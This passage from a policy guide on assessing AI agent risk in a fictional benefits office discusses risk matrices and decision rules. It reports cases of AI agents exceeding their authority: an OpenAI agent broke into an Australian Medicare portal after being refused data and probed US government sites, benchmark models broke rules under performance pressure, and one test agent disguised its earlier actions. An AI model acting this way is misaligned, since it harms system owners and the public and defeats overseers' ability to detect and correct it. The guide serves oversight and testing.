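AISI's rates for hacking are probably higher than a customer would see, because OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block hacking. Those safeguards help the benefits office less, because a filter that looks for cyber attacks would probably not flag an agent closing a benefit case, which is a normal office action. But AISI had told its agents to break into things, and a clerical agent starts with no such task. AISI's rates could therefore be too high or too low for the office's agent. Its tests still show that a capable model can go past a written limit without anyone tricking it.

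### Tests with performance targets

Agencies use performance targets, and researchers have tested how such targets affect AI agents. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks in which an ethical, legal or safety rule stood in the way of a performance indicator. Each task had one version in which the instructions directly demanded the outcome, and another in which the agent was only under pressure from the indicator, so any violation was on its own initiative.

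The models broke the rules in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most broke them in at least 25%. Some models later rated their own actions as unethical, so asking a model whether it understands the rules is a weak test of whether it will follow them. However, a model that can identify a violation afterwards could flag it for a person to review.

These scenarios deliberately apply strong pressure, so a rate of 25% does not mean that an office agent will break a rule in a quarter of its cases. The wide range between models is more useful because it suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) is a newer attempt to measure rule violations by persistent agents in realistic work environments. The fictional office could also run its own comparison, using the same blocked cases with and without a sentence about clearing the queue. If the agent attempts to overreach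 more often with the sentence, the office should delete it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent from outside government got into an Australian government system. OpenAI had given an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, a research task about spending on medicine. The agent tried to get information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it certain information, the agent found a way into the system.

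Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
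| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as low and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents |

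The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent also obtained aggregate health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept access. A briefing for the Australian minister on 18 September gave a similar account, although the agency's staff were still checking the logs that day.

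At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. Anthropic told the inquiry it had searched its own records and found no similar Australian cases.

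Australian ministers played down the harm, and the evidence so far supports them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old system with non-sensitive data. Kwon said the breach was not very sophisticated, which suggests that a human intruder could have managed it too.

Later information has cast doubt on some of the early reassurance. Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

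Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's email, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without it. An agency that has recorded no such incidents may have missed them, so an empty incident log is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### The US government websites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the SEC's data or systems.

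The Education Department's case is closer to Medicare's, except that the agent tried and failed to get data from the department's civil rights office. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) treats this as attempted hacking. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

SlashGear's *ChatGPT Goes Rogue* is sceptical of the whole story. It points out that nothing private leaked, compares the agents' behaviour to spam, and argues that tales of rogue agents help OpenAI by impressing investors and giving its leaders more influence over regulation. This scepticism is fair for the Census and SEC cases, where the agents collected publicly available information. It fits the Medicare case less well, because the agent there reached non-public files and the agency's own staff confirmed the weakness. OpenAI's possible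 motives are a good reason to check its account against the agencies' logs.

### Agents the agency never deployed

None of these agencies had approved the agents involved, so an assessment of only an agency's own systems would have missed them all. The fictional office needs a separate entry for outside agents, including those its claimants use. Although it cannot estimate how many will visit or what their owners have told them to do, it can find out which of its services outside software can reach, what lies behind each refusal message, and whether anyone would notice repeated attempts to get past one. For example, a security tester could make 20 such attempts on the claimant portal over a month. If staff notice only four, the office would probably miss most real attempts.

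The agency should also check who reads its public security inbox. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

Defences that stopped an earlier model may not stop a newer one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, reported in December 2026, in which AISI asked models to take over a well-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had permission to attack, so the test measured their ability to do so, not whether they would exceed their authority. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders took part, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official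 at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### An estimate for the fictional office

The office can now break overreach by its own agent into steps and estimate the probability of each. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

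| Step | Share | Number a year | Where a real figure would come from | How far the office controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled | | 200,000 | Case records | It can approve fewer |
| The approved route is blocked | 2% | 4,000 | A sample of old files | Partly, through clearer instructions |
| The agent attempts something outside its approved use | 5% | 200 | Tests with blocked cases | Little, beyond the choice of model and wording |
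| Its permissions allow the attempt to succeed | 10% | 20 | Account settings and access tests | Almost entirely |
| Nobody catches it before it does harm | 50% | 10 | Planted examples | Partly, through staff time |

200,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10 harmful acts a year

The 5% is by far the least certain figure. One assessor might argue for 0.1%, because the work is clerical and the instructions are clear. Another might argue for 30%, based on AISI's simulation. With the other figures unchanged, the first would expect one harmful act every five years, and the second would expect 60 a year. The published tests can't show which estimate is more accurate, because none of them involved an agent requesting documents for a benefits office.

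The office doesn't have to settle which estimate is right before acting. If it tightens the agent's permissions so that only 1% of attempts can succeed, the estimate falls from ten acts to one, and the pessimist's from 60 to six. A technician can check the permissions in an afternoon. Halving the 5% would also help, but rewording the agent's instructions might take months, and the office might still not know whether it had succeeded.

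Multiplying the figures assumes a single attempt per blocked case, which may underestimate the risk. The agent in the Medicare incident moved on to a second site when it failed at the first. If the fictional agent tries five different routes on each of its 200 cases, and each route has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works in a given case is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The office should then expect 82 successful attempts and 41 harmful acts. Its technician therefore has to consider everything the agent's account can do, including through combinations of permissions, not only its right to close cases.

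The 50% may be too high for a similar reason. The office would measure it with planted examples, which aren't disguised. When people publicly challenged the agent in AISI's most serious run, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Staff may catch half of an agent's ordinary errors but far fewer of the actions it has disguised.

### Testing the least-known figure

To replace the 5% with evidence, the office could build 300 blocked cases in its copy of the case system. The obstacle could be a required document that does not exist, two conflicting instructions, or a request that the system refuses without explanation. Each case should include a forbidden route that appears to work, such as a button that closes the case, so that testers can see whether the agent takes it. Testers should vary whether the instructions mention the forbidden route and whether anyone answers when the agent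 asks for help.

Testers should count every attempt by the agent to exceed its authority, including those that its permissions block. If they count only the successes, good permissions will make a reckless agent look cautious. An agent that stops, explains the problem and waits for a person has passed. If an agent stops in any other way, testers should record any reason given in the log and treat "I do not have access" as a warning, because the agent may have continued if it had access.

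If the agent makes no attempt in 300 cases, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. That would mean at most 40 attempts a year instead of 200 and, with the original 10% and 50%, at most two harmful acts. At three minutes a case, checking the results would take 15 hours. The bound holds only if the staged obstacles resemble real ones and the agent does not behave better because it recognises the test. Even a few attempts would be much clearer evidence than none, and the office should read the logs of those cases in full before it approves anything.

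## Describing worst cases and scoring them

The worst failure at the fictional benefits office might come from the agent acting within its permissions. The agent is allowed to request documents, and a long run of bad requests could stop thousands of payments. Before the office can weigh such a failure against smaller, more frequent ones, it needs a description precise enough for other people to dispute.

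### A worst case that someone can check

"The AI malfunctions and claimants lose money" gives a reviewer nothing to examine. The table shows a version that a reviewer could test.

| Element | Worst case for the fictional office | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | The supplier replaces the model without notice, and the new version asks every claimant for a housing certificate that the office no longer issues | Compare the 12 permitted document types with the forms still in use |
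| Failed safeguards | An upgrade to the payment software removes the setting that stops it suspending people over the agent's requests, and nobody compares suspensions with requests | Inspect the setting and ask who makes the comparison |
| People affected | 800 households each working day | Daily case counts |
| Time to discovery | 125 working days after the first suspension, because each one looks like an ordinary missed deadline | See how long past payment faults took to reach a manager |
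| Reversibility | The office can restore payments within a week but cannot undo evictions | Records of past payment failures |

Over 125 working days, the fault would affect 100,000 households. If emergency payments, compensation and staff time come to £1,000 per household, the total is £100 million. Each extra day before discovery adds £800,000, so a reviewer should question the fourth row most closely.

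The office also needs a probability, which it can build up step by step as it did for overreach. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024), from the US scientific advisory body, describes doing this with conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a model update introduces a fault of this kind. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the office fails to retest the agent. The payment setting is then missing in 40% of cases, and in half of those nobody notices for six months:

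0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1% a year

Conditional probabilities matter because safeguards often fail together. If one overstretched team handles testing, software settings and complaints, a lapse in the first task makes lapses in the others more likely. If the last three figures are 90%, 60% and 90%, the answer rises to almost 5%. All these numbers are invented, and a real office would have little evidence for some of them, but two assessors can still use the calculation to see exactly where they disagree.

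### Where scenarios come from

A workshop is the quickest source of worst cases. Following the UK Government's instruction to list even unlikely scenarios produces many candidates but no rule for choosing between them. The list also depends on who attends, and if nobody from the payments team comes, the automatic suspensions may not be mentioned.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) sets out a stricter method for national emergencies such as pandemics and power failures. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario has to be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as accurate data or historical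 precedent. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another.

Officials also have to settle on the scenario before they estimate its probability. For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), they first draft the scenario, then assess how likely it is within five years and how much harm it would do. If they estimated the probability first, they could make the scenario milder, without saying so, until the probability seemed acceptable.

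A single scenario can narrow people's thinking. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that editions before 2023 based their pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness. After Covid-19, the government moved towards using several varied scenarios to assess a risk's impacts. The fictional office should likewise describe both a slow failure, such as six months of suspensions, and a fast one, such as 20,000 cases closed overnight. Reading complaints every week would help with the slow failure but come too late for the fast one.

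Precedents are harder to find for a new kind of AI. An office can look for precedents for each part of the scenario instead of dismissing the mass suspension as implausible just because no agent has yet caused one. Suppliers do replace models, and software upgrades do lose settings.

System safety analysis begins with the losses that people will not accept and works back to their causes. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, applied it to Dutch social security, using documents and interviews with experts. They proceeded in four steps:

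1. They listed six losses, including benefits that people fail to claim, wrong amounts and unjust investigations. They also named three hazards that could cause them: flawed logic, flawed information, and citizens who misunderstand the part that algorithms play.
2. They mapped who controls each process and what feedback that person or system receives. The map ran from individual algorithms up to managers, boards and ministries.
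3. They looked for unsafe actions within the process, within the agency and outside it.
4. They combined these into scenarios that show how a loss could come about.

One of their scenarios concerns SUWInet, a network through which Dutch agencies automatically exchange data. Agencies may define the same term differently, and a change in one database can have automatic effects elsewhere. The fictional office has a small version of this problem, because its payment software acts on requests that the agent creates. A map of controls would show this connection even if nobody in the room had thought of it. Like New Zealand's worst-case questions, it would also catch harm from a system that works as designed.

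The method takes a lot of work, and its results can be very general. Segeren and colleagues found it difficult to specify losses and hazards for such a wide system, and they left detailed safety constraints out of their study. They also warn that deciding what to include can make the analysis subjective. Because their scenarios have no probabilities, an office can use them to find a worst case but not to rank it. A sensible office would map only the agent and the systems it touches, then write the worst of the resulting scenarios to the national register's standard.

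### The UK toolkit's scores

The UK Government tells project teams to score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and then to multiply the two scores. Its bands for likelihood and for financial loss are:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
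| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

Suppose the fictional office compares the mass suspension with a year in which 2,000 faulty letters cost £50 each to correct. It puts the chance of such a year at 40%.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 40% | £100,000 | £40,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Mass suspension | 1% | £100 million | £1 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |
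| The same, with ten times the loss | 1% | £1 billion | £10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| The same, but found within five days | 2% | £4 million | £80,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The letters rank above the mass suspension, although the suspension's expected loss is 25 times as large. Raising the suspension's cost to £1 billion would not change its score because the top band has no upper limit.

The last row shows that the score doesn't reflect prevention either. Suppose a daily check guarantees that staff find the fault within five working days. The chance rises to 2% because the calculation no longer includes the step in which nobody notices for six months. But no more than 4,000 households lose their payments, and the expected loss falls by at least £920,000, while the score stays at 5. A manager who has to show falling scores would instead spend the money on letters, because reducing the chance of a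 bad year for letters from 40% to 19% lowers their score from 9 to 6, even though it saves only an expected £21,000.

The toolkit's other rules can widen the gap. Its likelihood scale doesn't specify a time period. Over five years, the chance of at least one bad year for letters is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, which raises their score to 15. The chance of a mass suspension over the same period is 4.9%, so its score stays at 5.

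Teams may also use the highest impact score when a risk has several outcomes. A delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service counts as catastrophic, and the band does not specify how many people must wait. If a few claimants wait two days for a corrected letter, the letters could score 3 × 5 = 15 even on a one-year view. That band may suit an online service that normally responds in seconds, but a benefits office measures delays in days.

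### Cox's critique and the replies to it

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of these grids and noted that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The problem is worst when common events do little harm and rare ones do a great deal. The matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it puts risks in the wrong order more often than a coin toss would. Administrative risks often follow this pattern, as do the two risks in the example.

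Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's main result in plain terms. The result concerns when a matrix agrees with a numerical ranking. One of Cox's conditions is that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category. Suppose the fictional office calls scores of 15 or more "high" and scores of 5 or less "low". Its matrix then breaks this condition. An 80% chance of losing just over £50,000 sits at the bottom edge of a high cell, with an expected loss of about £40,000, while the £1 billion suspension is rated low, with an expected loss of £10 million.

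Moving the boundary between the categories would not solve this. The cell for likelihood 1 and impact 5 includes both a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £1.1 million, with an expected loss of £11, and a 4% chance of losing £1 billion, with an expected loss of £40 million. The office would exaggerate the first risk if it rated the cell high, and understate the second if it rated the cell low. Because the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, a matrix that meets Cox's condition cannot place any risk from that band in the top category, however large the loss.

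Multiplying the scores adds a further distortion. Each step up the financial scale means a loss four or five times as large. An assessor should add scores on such a scale, just as 10² × 10³ is found by adding the exponents to get 10⁵, not multiplying them to get 10⁶. The letters and the suspension would then tie at 6. Multiplication gives two middling scores a higher result than a high and a low score with the same sum, and a remote worst case nearly always has one high and one low score.

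*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. It recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. Its authors were developing a tool based on attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to a breach.

Practitioners have defended the matrix on other grounds. Talbot (2018) accepts that it has many limitations and can mislead inexperienced or biased users, but argues that it brings some consistency to setting priorities, keeps workshops focused and presents complicated information concisely. In a separate reply to the critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but objects that they study the matrix apart from the information people use with it. He compares their approach to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how patients take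 the drug.

He has a point about meetings, since an experienced chair who saw the mass suspension ranked below faulty letters would probably move it up. But the office had good inputs in this example, and the matrix discarded them. If people have to override the result to get a sensible order, the record should show the figures and reasons they used, because the score will mislead anyone who reads it later.

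A stronger defence of the matrix is that the numbers are unreliable. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature, that people will apply them inconsistently, and that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risk wherever they have discretion. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure of 1%, but they do not favour the matrix, since an assessor still has to estimate a probability to choose a band. The office also knows more about the size of the loss than about its probability, and the open-ended top band discards the information about size.

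### Whether weighting or risk appetite cures the fault

The UK Government allows teams to weight scores by the relative importance of the risk. For example, a team might give less weight to financial risks in an internal system and more to people's ability to contest a decision. If the letters and the suspension belong to the same category, they get the same weight and their order doesn't change. If they belong to different categories, the suspension needs a weight more than 1.8 times that of the letters to rank above them.

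If the office gives harm to people a weight of 2 and leaves the letters at 1, the suspension scores 10 and ranks first. But the weight also doubles the score of every trivial risk in the same category, and a £1 billion suspension still scores only 10. The office could choose a special weight for each risk, but it would then be setting the order by judgement, and the arithmetic would add nothing.

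Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. The toolkit has examples at five levels, from "averse" to "eager", for each category of risk. At the averse level, which is the strictest, a department has no appetite for AI projects with "a high chance of repercussions" for people's well-being. A project with a 1% chance of 100,000 households losing their income would still pass, because 1% is not a high chance.

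The averse level for legal risk is much stricter and excludes any project that could face a legal challenge, even if the challenge is highly unlikely to succeed. This would stop the mass suspension, but also almost anything else a benefits office could do with AI, including the letters.

Departments can fix part of this problem by adapting and replacing these examples, as the toolkit instructs. They can also replace the likelihood bands, which the toolkit offers only as one possible scale. The fictional office might set a maximum annual chance it will accept of wrongly stopping payments to 1,000 or more households. That limit would apply to the suspension regardless of its score. The office would still have to choose the limit, which depends on its rule for deciding about remote worst cases.

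### Losses far above the top band

In 2015, the Australian government began using an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Caetano and colleagues describe how it compared tax records with welfare records. Previously, staff had reviewed some of the discrepancies and gathered more evidence before deciding that anyone owed money. Under the new system, a discrepancy triggered a letter, and if the person did not respond, the system raised a debt.

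The comparison treated income as if people earned it evenly over the year. A hypothetical student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and claim benefits only in the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning throughout her claim. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it with old payslips or be issued a debt.

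After a class action, the government agreed to repay over A$750 million that it had recovered unlawfully, wipe more than A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts and pay compensation. At 50 pence to the Australian dollar, the repayments alone come to over £375 million. Under the UK toolkit, that loss would get the same impact score as a loss of £1.1 million. The financial figure also leaves out much of the harm, since thousands of people suffered distress, financial hardship or mental health problems.

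In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayment. The damage to public trust alone would put it in the toolkit's top band. Segeren and colleagues call it the most notable Dutch case of harm to citizens involving algorithms, and they link the attention it drew to the creation of a public algorithm register and a national algorithm watchdog. They also say a political focus on efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s played an important part in starting the affair.

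Neither disaster required unpredictable AI. Robodebt applied a fixed rule and would have passed any consistency test, and the Dutch affair began long before agencies had language-model agents.

### One fault in every case

People make mistakes too, but a machine's errors can deserve more attention because its worst year can be far worse, even when the average number of errors is the same. Suppose caseworkers handle 200,000 cases a year and make independent mistakes in 0.5% of them. The office should expect 1,000 errors a year, and chance alone would almost always keep the total between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose an automated rule has a 0.5% chance each year of getting every case wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. The average is still 1,000 errors a year, but the office should expect 200,000 errors in about one year out of 200 and none in the rest.

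The office can hire enough staff to correct errors that arise one at a time, but not errors that affect many claimants at once. A correction that takes an hour when one claimant rings could take months when 200,000 need it at the same time, and the telephone lines would fail before staff could start the corrections.

Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since a badly written manual can mislead a whole department. But people work slowly, and some notice when a rule produces absurd results. Caetano and colleagues point out that staff can decide a standard process is wrong and act to correct it, whereas a machine keeps following its instructions at a scale no person could match. They also note that front-line staff get immediate feedback from angry claimants, while an automated system may get none.

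AI agents complicate this contrast because their behaviour varies. The fictional agent might request the obsolete certificate in only 60% of cases. This would reduce the number of suspensions but make the fault harder to recognise, since many claimants in the same position would have no trouble.

### Scores that keep the size of the loss

The national register separates small probabilities that the AI toolkit groups together. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the register has five likelihood bands, each covering probabilities about five times as high as the one before. The lowest band is under 0.2% and the highest is over 25%. Three of the five fall within the toolkit's bottom band of under 5%.

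The fictional office could set each band ten times higher than the last, add the scores instead of multiplying them, and include enough impact bands to cover the largest loss it can describe.

| Likelihood in a year | Score | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 | £10,000 to £100,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2 | £100,000 to £1 million | 2 |
| 1% to 10% | 3 | £1 million to £10 million | 3 |
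| 10% to 100% | 4 | £10 million to £100 million | 4 |
| | | £100 million to £1 billion | 5 |
| | | £1 billion to £10 billion | 6 |

If a figure on a boundary goes into the higher band, the letters score 4 + 2 = 6, the suspension scores 3 + 5 = 8, and the £1 billion suspension scores 9. The order is now right, but the scores are still rough. Two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss, so only a gap of at least two points guarantees the right order.

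The office can also give a range where it cannot justify a single probability. The Cabinet Office attaches a confidence rating to each score in the register and draws lines on the matrix to show the uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. Even a range that wide is useful because it stops readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement.

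A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to rank two risks. The mass suspension has a larger expected loss than the letters if its annual chance is above £40,000 ÷ £100 million, or 0.04% (one in 2,500). One assessor might put that chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, and they would still agree on which risk is larger. Anyone who wants to rank the letters higher has to argue that the chance is below 0.04%, which is a much more useful argument than whether the likelihood score should be 1 or 2.

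A department can avoid reducing a risk to one scenario by drawing a curve that shows the chance of exceeding each level of loss. The UK toolkit already includes a dashboard that shows the chances of different degrees of success and failure, so the department could display the curve without designing a new form. The table gives hypothetical points on such a curve for the fictional office, with all the agent's failures combined.

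| Annual loss of at least | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 35% | 41% | 50% |
| £1 million | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| £10 million | 0.1% | 2% | 7% |
| £100 million | 0.05% | 1% | 5% |

Each row includes the rows below it, so the 3% chance of losing at least £1 million includes the 1% chance of losing at least £100 million. Multiplying each slice of loss by the central chance of reaching the top of that slice gives a minimum for the expected loss:

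£100,000 × 0.41 + £900,000 × 0.03 + £9 million × 0.02 + £90 million × 0.01 = £1.148 million

About 94% of that total comes from the part of the loss above £1 million, where the toolkit's scale stops. The estimates also spread out towards the bottom of the table: the high estimate is less than one and a half times the low one for a loss of £100,000, but a hundred times the low one for £100 million. The approving officer can therefore see how much the worst cases contribute to the total and how uncertain the estimates for them are.

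A curve in pounds still requires someone to put a price on an eviction. The national register assesses harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and economic damage. The fictional office could draw a second curve for the number of households that go more than a week without a payment they are owed. Caseworkers and claimants could then argue about the figures without having to agree on a monetary value for that harm.

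## Deciding how much weight a remote worst case deserves

The fictional benefits office can now describe a mass suspension of payments and put rough bounds on its probability. It still has to decide whether that remote risk justifies giving up some or all of the savings from the agent. Economists, philosophers and safety regulators have proposed several rules for such decisions, and these rules lead to different choices from the same figures.

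### Three options and six rules

Suppose the office has three options:

- The full agent requests documents and drafts letters. It saves £3 million a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing the £100 million mass suspension.
- The read-only agent lists the missing documents, but a caseworker makes every request. It saves £1.8 million a year. Its chance of causing the same loss is 0.05%, because caseworkers could still copy a faulty list into thousands of requests.
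- With no agent, the office saves nothing and has no such loss.

| Rule | Full agent | Read-only agent | No agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | £2.0m | £1.75m | £0 | Full |
| The same, ignoring chances below 0.1% | £2.0m | £1.8m | £0 | Full |
| Least bad worst outcome (maximin) | −£97m | −£98.2m | £0 | None |
| Best average over the worst 1% of years | −£97m | −£3.2m | £0 | None |
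| Highest expected value under a 0.1% annual ceiling | Barred | £1.75m | £0 | Read-only |
| Highest expected value at the bad end of a range | −£2.0m | £1.6m | £0 | Read-only |

### Expected value

To find an option's expected value, the office subtracts the expected loss from the savings. This gives £3 million − 1% × £100 million = £2.0 million for the full agent, and £1.8 million − 0.05% × £100 million = £1.75 million for the read-only one. The main argument for choosing the option with the highest expected value is that a government that makes hundreds of such choices can expect to gain more this way than by any other rule. Its gains will also be fairly steady if the losses are independent and none is ruinous.

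Failures at different agencies are unlikely to be independent when the agencies buy from the same few suppliers. If 50 agencies each ran a full agent on the same model, they would save a total of £150 million a year, but one faulty update could hit them all at once and cost £5 billion.

The £100 million also covers only emergency payments, compensation and staff time. It leaves out the harm to 100,000 households while they wait for their money, including distress and evictions. The full agent has a higher expected value than the read-only agent only if the office values that harm at less than about £263 per household, which is very low.

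### Ignoring small probabilities

Nobody can assess every conceivable disaster, so planners often ignore those below some probability. New Zealand's entry test, for instance, leaves out "highly unlikely" impacts. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) gives the example of a building code that covers only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance of occurring.

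A cut-off makes the decision sensitive to small changes in the estimate. With a 1% cut-off, an assessor who lowers the full agent's chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9% removes the whole £100 million from the calculation. An assessor could also split the mass suspension into ten separate causes with a 0.1% chance each and ignore them all.

Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with lower and lower cut-offs to see whether the decision changes. In the office's example, the full agent stays ahead whether the cut-off is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. But if the full agent also had a 0.02% chance of a £2 billion failure affecting all 200,000 cases, its expected value would fall by £400,000, putting the read-only agent ahead. A 0.1% cut-off would exclude this failure and leave the full agent ahead.

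### Extreme losses

For some risks, lowering the cut-off might never settle the decision. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that past observations teach people little about extreme events because they include so few. If the scale of possible shocks is uncertain, any finite amount of data leaves a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster shrinks relatively slowly as the disaster gets larger. In Weitzman's model, the harm to welfare grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

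A modeller can remove the infinity by capping the loss, but the answer then depends on a cap that nobody can justify. In one of Weitzman's examples, which puts a very high value on survival, avoiding a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe is worth about 83% of all consumption. He objected to the usual practice of discarding the tail because doing so sets small, imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0".

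Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs strong assumptions. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Welfare at that level is proportional to −c^(1−α), where a larger α means a stronger aversion to loss. The expected loss is finite only if:

k + 2 − α > 0

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. So a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. The theorem also requires welfare to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic because a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision.

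Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcome, that outcome gives no reason to choose one policy over another. He finds no convincing case of an infinite expected loss, but he agrees that extreme events sometimes matter enormously.

Weitzman accepts that the problem is less severe when strong prior knowledge puts an upper bound on the total damage. A benefits office usually has such knowledge, since it can count its claimants and estimate the most that each could lose. It can therefore calculate a finite expected loss, although the largest losses may still determine its decision.

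Without such a limit, anyone can win an argument by inventing a large enough disaster. Suppose a critic claims that the full agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a chain of events that costs £10,000 trillion. The expected loss would be £10 million, more than three times the agent's annual savings. But someone else could make the same claim about delays in a benefits office with no agent. The office needs a reason to believe that the disaster could happen and that its choice would change the probability.

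### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The office would choose no agent, since the full agent's worst year costs £97 million (a £100 million loss minus £3 million in savings) and the read-only agent's costs £98.2 million. If the office had to use an agent, maximin would require the full one, because its larger savings offset slightly more of the loss, even though it is 20 times as likely to cause the disaster.

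The £0 figure for using no agent also needs scrutiny, because caseworkers can misread a badly written manual and a backlog can leave people without money. An assessor who describes the worst case for the agent should also describe the worst case for the existing service.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains when maximin might still make sense, drawing on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the other options could have outcomes they can hardly accept. Under Stephen Gardiner's core precautionary principle, a government should act to avoid the worst outcome when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

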